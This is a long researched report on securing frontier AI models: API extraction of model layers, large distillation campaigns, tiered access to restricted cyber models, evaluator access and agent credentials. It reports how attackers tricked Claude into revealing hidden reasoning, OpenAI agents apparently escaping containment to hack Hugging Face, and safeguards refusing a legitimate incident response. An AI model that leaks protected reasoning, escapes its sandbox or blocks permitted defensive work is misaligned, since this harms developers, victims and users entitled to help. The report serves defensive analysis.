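If h has 2,048 entries, the scores in z can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, however large the vocabulary. Anyone who obtains the scores for enough prompts can count those ways to find the model's width (the length of h). They can also reconstruct W, apart from a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores.

Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that part of a commercial model can be copied through its API. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

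The APIs reported probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but they also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Together, the two features revealed far more than either did alone. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers alerted them. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the reported probabilities.

The loss was small, because nobody can run a model from its final layer alone and the method does not extend to the layers beneath. Providers also gave up little by restricting access to probabilities, because most customers only want the text. The other way of copying a model uses the text it produces.

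### Copying abilities by distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. It sends a stronger model many programming tasks, saves each prompt x and reply y, and then adjusts its own model's weights θ to make those replies more probable. In symbols, it minimises

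L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

where the sum runs over all the saved pairs. The student ends up with different weights from the teacher, and possibly a different architecture, but it writes more like the teacher on tasks of that kind. The company never needs the teacher's weights, so the defences around them do not help.

CNAS describes several other ways to use a stronger model in training. The stronger model can write new practice tasks, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. It can also supply its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before a final answer.

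Most distillation is ordinary practice. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI has sold tools for distilling its models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, usually through accounts they are not entitled to hold.

### The disclosures of February 2026

The most detailed early account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

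DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax each wanted to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, programming or using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past censorship. Moonshot's requests covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

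Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. The range of evidence is plausible, but Anthropic described it without publishing it and competes with the companies it accused.

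In response, Anthropic built classifiers to recognise distillation requests and tools to detect accounts acting together. It shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types resellers had exploited most often. Finally, it began work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training competing models.

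Other developers reported similar activity that month. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI told US lawmakers DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences. Google disclosed a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

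### Why limits on each account miss coordinated accounts

Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a provider might not notice. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over two months that would be about 11 exchanges a day for each account. A programmer whose agent sends a request at every step could easily exceed that in a morning.

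If a distiller wants N exchanges in D days and the provider allows each account L a day, the number of accounts needed is

A = N / (L × D)

If each account is limited to 100 exchanges a day, collecting 16 million exchanges in 60 days takes about 2,700 accounts. Halving the limit doubles the number of accounts needed, but it also halves the number of exchanges available to each honest customer. A network of 20,000 accounts could collect the same total in the same time under a limit of 14 a day, a limit that would make the service nearly useless for programming.

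Later disclosures allow the same calculation for individual campaigns. Lawfare summarises Anthropic's letter to lawmakers about a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The other figures come from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
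| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |

Only the last rate is high enough to look unusual for a single account, and a busy software company might match it. The rates are averages, so some accounts may have sent much more.

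The provider therefore has to compare accounts. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. A US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. According to Semafor, OpenAI looks for users who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

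Closing accounts one by one achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. CNAS found a reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against those accounts together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

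When a campaign is spread across several providers, none of them sees all of it. CNAS proposes that companies share hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so that they can find matches without showing each other what their customers wrote. It says uncertainty over US competition and privacy law slows this kind of cooperation, and it wants the government to state clearly what the law allows.

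The US agencies also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. This could make stolen data less useful even when the provider isn't certain enough to close an account. However, customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. The advisory also reports that some distillers already test replies for such countermeasures.

### The hunt for hidden reasoning

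By autumn 2026, several campaigns were aimed at chains of thought. These make good training data because they contain the reasoning as well as the answer, which is why US developers often hide them.

Claude's API gave customers a reference to Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. To keep long conversations coherent, customers could send the reference back with their next message, and the API would retrieve the reasoning so that Claude could continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, presented them in new sessions and induced Claude to write out the reasoning. This made Claude a confused deputy, because it had access to text that the person prompting it did not.

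Anthropic said it was introducing new defences against this. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a conversation, because attackers often edit them to make Claude reveal that reasoning.

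Content checks remain vulnerable to repeated attempts. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that worked.

OpenAI reported a similar problem on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated interactions with OpenAI's models to make them reproduce protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

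The volumes had also grown. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 3.4 million to Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in 17 days of June and July.

These totals are an imperfect measure of distillation because Moonshot and DeepSeek were also forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passing off its answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges for training. The rest would count as resale rather than distillation. The forwarding also exposed customers' data. One DeepSeek user's requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

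Safeguards made some difference. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when Anthropic's filters interfered, and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it had not opened to the general public.

### The dispute over national security

US officials have treated distillation as a security threat since at least April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, issued a memorandum about "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China. He argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can strip out their guardrails (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The White House planned to share information about these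 campaigns with US companies, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*).

CNAS argues that distillation undermines US controls on chip exports, because Chinese developers can use American computing power to produce their training data. It also notes that Chinese military and security bodies use DeepSeek's models. Because competent, commercially minded companies put effort into distillation, CNAS infers that it works. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that companies will keep distilling models as long as the penalties are trivial. It recommends considering trade restrictions and sanctions, along with minimum standards for defence. IAPS concedes that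 experts disagree about how much distillation helps, but thinks the potential harm justifies acting anyway.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, objects to the term "distillation attack". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he accepts that companies should stop people from breaking into APIs or tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning, but wants to call this abuse or jailbreaking. He worries that lawmakers will restrict a standard technique, or the Chinese open models that many Western academics and small companies rely on. Elon Musk testified that his company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Lambert's institute also distils other companies' models, so he has a stake, as Anthropic does.

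In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that distillation is not legally theft, because copyright does not cover a model's unaided output, distillation does not copy a patented method, and answers available to any customer are hardly trade secrets. He would instead use computer crime law to pursue the false accounts and stolen credentials. He accepted that the trade-secret argument would change if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. The September reports contain some evidence that they did, so that part of his argument needs revisiting.

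Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the United States of a double standard, citing two early chatbots, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, that also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. The paper's example of the American company behind the programming tool Cursor is weaker, because the company built its model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published for others to use. The paper also argues that Chinese developers made real advances in model architecture, which nobody can copy from a model's answers. This is a good reply to the claim that all of China's progress comes from distillation, but a company can invent a better architecture and still train the model on Claude's answers.

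Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, likewise describes the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. CNAS, Sokhansanj and Lambert all want to stop people from evading API controls, and CNAS and Sokhansanj both want companies to share information about evasion. Fraudulent access is enough to justify those measures, even if distillation contributes little. Broad sanctions or limits on open models would have much larger downsides, so justifying them would require evidence that distillation contributes a lot.

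### What would show how much distillation contributes

The numbers published so far mostly measure effort. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. CNAS says the total was larger "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among three companies, but an even split would make each share about 8 to 21 times as large as R1's dataset. The real split was very uneven. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens.

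Sokhansanj draws the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's small share, because DeepSeek makes some of China's best models. But the February figure covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service. DeepSeek used Claude much more heavily in July, with 12.1 million exchanges, though that was too late to explain models it had already released.

The US agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They cite the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but neither shows how much the resulting models improved. They also get the dates wrong, saying that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that, and R1 had already been released in January 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points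 out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

Comparing finished models doesn't show how much they gained from distillation either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles. CNAS notes that this could mean programming skill is easier to distil, or that Chinese developers gave it priority. Distillation can also be indirect. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT's answers to train a small model that extracts text from documents, then trains a new model on the extracted text. It is hard to say how much of the final model came from GPT.

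A direct test of how much distillation helps would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this for a leading Chinese model because they lack the starting model and both sets of data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are feasible, and they should include a third version trained on the same amount of data from open-weight models. If that version did as well as the one trained on Claude's answers, blocking access to Claude would achieve little. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study this question, along with whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether safeguards carry over to the student model.

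Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Its September report gives no scores, model sizes or quantities of data for these experiments. Publishing these details would let other researchers repeat the tests with open models for comparison.

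## Restricting a model to approved users

A developer that doubts its API checks can limit a model to organisations it has approved. The weights stay on the developer's servers, as with any API, but few people can get credentials. Developers mostly do this for cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may send the same prompt. Both may ask the model to find flaws in an operating system, one to repair them and the other to break in, so the developer vets the person as well as the request.

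Anthropic announced the best-known restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that in tests the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in). Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at launch, and around 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that the company knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for a general release.

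In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocks some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as "the same underlying model", so approved customers get the model that everyone else uses, with fewer filters.

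### Whom the developer has to trust

*Cyber Verification Program* explains the scheme Anthropic now uses to admit security teams. Each step depends on the person responsible acting honestly and competently.

| Step | What happens | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The applicant describes its security work and, for the higher tiers, supplies evidence such as an accreditation | Anthropic's reviewers and whoever issued the evidence |
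| Identity proof | A person shows government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; an organisation also gives its registration number | The issuers of the documents |
| Issue of credentials | On most products, the customer's administrator chooses which staff get access | The administrator, and any cloud company in between |
| Usage conditions | The customer agrees to use the model only for its own security work, unless Anthropic approves a service for clients | The customer's staff |
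| Logging | Anthropic retains data to monitor for misuse, with some exemptions | Anthropic, which may hold the customer's secrets |
| Revocation | Anthropic can withdraw access, and the customer removes staff who leave | Anthropic to notice misuse, the customer to keep its list current |

Anthropic relies on customers' own statements about many of their safeguards. An organisation applying for the more powerful tiers attests that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outbound network connections.

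In Anthropic's developer console, the lowest tier accepts API keys only if they expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026 that tier will accept no API keys, and the higher tiers already require customers to turn them off. Short-lived credentials don't stop an approved employee from letting an outsider use the model.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

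On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise attributes the other details to Bloomberg's source.

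Bloomberg reported that an employee of an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in. The group then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the guess drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for cyberattacks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement.

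Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* described the inquiry as ongoing and its scope as unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since, so the public does not know which vendor was involved or what Anthropic changed.

If the reported account is right, the server did not properly check whether the person making the request was approved for that model. Under complete mediation, it would check this on every request, so guessing an address would not be enough to gain access. The Next Web says the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor that held credentials. AI companies commonly hire contractors for jobs such as testing models and have good reason to give them access, but each contractor's staff, computers and passwords then become part of the boundary around the model.

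David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The risk also grows with the number of organisations. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. Anthropic expanded its program by roughly that much in June, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, though it required the new members to meet security criteria. This group reportedly had help from someone with legitimate access, so Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have breached the model doesn't follow.

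### What each tier unlocks

Since October 2026, Anthropic has divided approved security users into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
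| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Nobody needs approval for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws.

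OpenAI announced its own scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) in February 2026, and aimed from the start to admit more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the scheme with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access, as they stood in May, using a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system ran the affected version. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration but declined to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, also ran it against a live system. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be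 much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, customers need Daybreak Red, the highest tier, plus separate approval for the model. They must also use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication.

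GPT-6 Cyber is much more capable as well as more permissive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model. OpenAI rates its cyber abilities as "Critical", up from "High" for the previous cyber model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training adds a safeguard after users are approved, but it depends on the model behaving as trained.

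### When a government limits the users

On 12 June 2026, the US government overrode a developer's choice of customers by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DW reports that the order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that officials acted after receiving reports of a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that affected Fable's limits on cyber tasks. The public version depended on those filters to prevent users from accessing its more dangerous abilities.

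Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. An API key doesn't reveal its user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls that check users' nationality.

The government withdrew the order about three weeks later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide and to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners until it could offer assurances about its cyber safeguards.

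### Deeper access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators test whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work, so they often need more access than any customer has. Someone who can only send prompts sees a limited number of replies and may misjudge what caused them. An evaluator measuring a model's full abilities may also need a version without safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and British government institutes for testing. After Claude models reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, read transcripts and question staff for an initial eight weeks.

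Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The paper draws on 39 experts to set out the risks of such access, and it adopts three levels. AL1, or "black-box" access, lets an evaluator send prompts and read replies. AL2 adds partial access to the model's workings, such as token probabilities or the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). AL3 gives full access to the weights, internal computations and training data.

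Their access-risk matrix rates each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for several threats. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

| What the evaluator can reach | Levels | Threats rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | AL1–AL2 | Bypassing safeguards |
| Model internals, read only | AL2–AL3 | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with power to change them | AL2–AL3 | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, use for real-world harm, access that outlasts its permission |
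| System prompts and settings | AL1–AL2 | None |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Rebuilding the model's abilities, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and environment | AL1–AL2 | Access that outlasts its permission |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts its permission |

The ability to change a model ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. RUSI recommends fine-tuning models only in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If the altered copy never returns to the developer's main service, tampering with it can't affect customers.

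The high rating for ordinary prompts needs careful interpretation. Developers invite evaluators to find ways past the safeguards, so preventing such discoveries would defeat the purpose. It makes more sense to control what happens to the findings. RUSI suggests agreed rules for disclosing them and a time limit on the testing. It also recommends credentials that expire automatically and secure environments where evaluators can work with the weights but not export them.

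Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say they should change as evidence accumulates. The ratings are based on expert judgement, published research and incidents that mostly did not involve evaluators. The matrix is therefore more useful for deciding which protections to discuss than for estimating how likely a leak is. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving evaluators "sufficient access", but the code does not define the term.

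### Defenders who cannot get in

Restrictions can stop defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse a break-in at its systems, not yet knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

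Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The attackers' data, and the credentials it mentioned, stayed inside the company.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" and that attackers don't respect guardrails. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised choosing and testing a self-hosted model before an attack happens.

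The disclosure's argument is stronger. Removing the filters for everyone would have helped Hugging Face, but also anyone sending the same commands to plan a break-in. The case also isn't evidence that criminals had a better model, because the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

Approval in advance would be a more targeted remedy, and Anthropic's lowest tier now covers incident response. But an organisation has to apply before it needs help, because even a two-day review is slow during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI invited Hugging Face into a restricted programme only after the incident, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

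*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on cannot afford them. Axios raises the broader issue of AI companies' power, since they now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

Anthropic gives more people the model's results without letting them prompt it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This is a sound use of least privilege, although a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used code would interest attackers too. A code scanner also wouldn't have analysed Hugging Face's logs. For work like that, Anthropic plans to put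 Mythos inside security companies' products, which again makes vendors part of the security boundary.

### How long a restriction is useful

Restricting one company's model becomes less useful as other companies' models catch up. Anthropic expected models with similar cyber abilities to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, came out in June and reportedly performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model.

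Supporters of restriction reply that a temporary lead is the whole purpose. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla used Mythos Preview to identify and patch 271 in Firefox. Each repair remains useful after attackers get a comparable model. However, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, because attackers can still exploit any that aren't repaired in time.

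### What verification costs lawful users

Approved users must spend time on verification and give up some privacy. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days, which may be awkward for a company whose prompts describe its own weaknesses. Anthropic is building a system that would keep this data in the customer's infrastructure and monitor it there.

Small firms face more paperwork than large ones. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These demands are reasonable for access to a model that writes attack tools, since a criminal could easily set up a company just to apply. But they exclude some competent people. An independent researcher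 can get Defense Access with a photo ID, but can't apply for the tier that covers writing exploits, however good their record.

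## How tools and credentials give a model authority to act

Operators usually choose an agent's tools and credentials before they know what anyone will ask it to do, so an agent often holds more authority than its current task needs.

### One tool call, step by step

The shop's order look-up only read a record. Now suppose Priya, who works in the support team, asks an internal assistant to correct the delivery address on order 5512. The harness sends the model her message with a description of each tool, and the call follows the same route as the look-up:

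1. The model writes a request. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a request contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input, which here is the order number and the new address. So far this is only text, and the order has not changed.
2. The harness parses the request, meaning that it picks out the tool's name and the input. It can also refuse the request at this point, for example if the address is blank.
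3. The harness attaches a database password from its own settings and sends the command to the order system, which checks the password and changes the record.
4. The harness returns the result to the model under the same identifier.

The authority to change the order comes from the password, which the model never needs to see. The order system would carry out the same command from a nightly script or from a thief with the password. It also can't determine why the model wrote the command. Priya may have asked for that change, the model may have misread the order number, or someone may have planted an instruction in a document the model read.

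Step 2 is the shop's last chance to check the command against Priya's request, but some tools bypass it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers. These tools have usually finished running by the time the shop's harness receives the reply. The shop can decide whether to enable such a tool, but it can't inspect each call before it runs.

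### Four kinds of credential

If the assistant changes the address on order 5521 instead of 5512, the credential determines what else a mistake like this could have affected and how easily the shop could work out what happened.

| Credential | What a mistaken or manipulated call could reach | What the order system's log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's own logged-in session | Everything Priya can reach | Priya, as if she had made the change herself |
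| A delegated token with limited scope | The operations Priya approved, on any record the token covers | Priya, and the application she approved |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | The account, with no sign of which program or person was behind the change |
| The agent's own identity | Whatever the shop has assigned to the agent, including records Priya may not be allowed to open | The agent, but Priya only if the harness passes on her name |

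A session is the easiest credential to set up, because the agent works in a browser where an employee, Priya, has already logged in. The agent cannot exceed her authority, but it gets all of it, including access to her email and payslips. Its actions are also logged under her name, so if the agent changes order 5521, the log will show that Priya changed it, even if she denies it.

A delegated token can be much narrower, but only if someone chooses a narrow scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a programming assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If the user connects the assistant to GitHub with the older type of personal token and gives that token full repository scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project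 the user can access. The summary needs only two read-only tools in one project, and GitHub also offers tokens that a user can restrict this tightly. But the user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs permission to write code, and the one after that may involve another project, so issuing one broad token is a reasonable way to avoid repeating the setup.

Shared service accounts make an incident harder to investigate. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional exercise for security teams, describes a hotel-booking company whose support agent still uses a credential from its prototype stage. The credential can read and write every customer's data, and nobody added it to the list of credentials that expire after 90 days. The agent starts editing records that no support ticket mentioned. The cause could be a fault in the agent, an outsider using the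 credential, or a customer who manipulated the agent with an instruction in a ticket, and the team has to respond before it knows which.

Giving each agent its own identity solves part of this problem, because the shop can see which agent acted and cut off that agent alone. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note that industry guidance recommends doing this. However, such an agent may have more authority than the person instructing it. If the assistant can read every order but Priya handles only British ones, she could ask it for a French customer's address and get it. The assistant would be a confused deputy. To prevent this, the harness or the order system has to check Priya's permissions as well as the assistant's.

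### Delegated tokens and the Model Context Protocol

Most delegated tokens follow OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account, such as permission to see a calendar, without handing over the password. Agents increasingly use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. A company that wants agents to use its product runs an MCP server, which lists the available tools and carries out calls to them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year.

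*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows one request under the rules published on 28 July 2026. A user asks a desktop assistant to fetch a presentation from the company's file store, which the assistant has never used before.

1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The file store refuses it and replies with directions to its authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
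2. The assistant identifies itself to the authorisation server. The user logs in there and approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues a token that is valid only at this file store.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the file store checks it each time.
5. If the assistant tries something outside the token's scope, such as deleting a file, the file store refuses and names the missing permission. The assistant can then ask the authorisation server for it, a process known as step-up authorisation.

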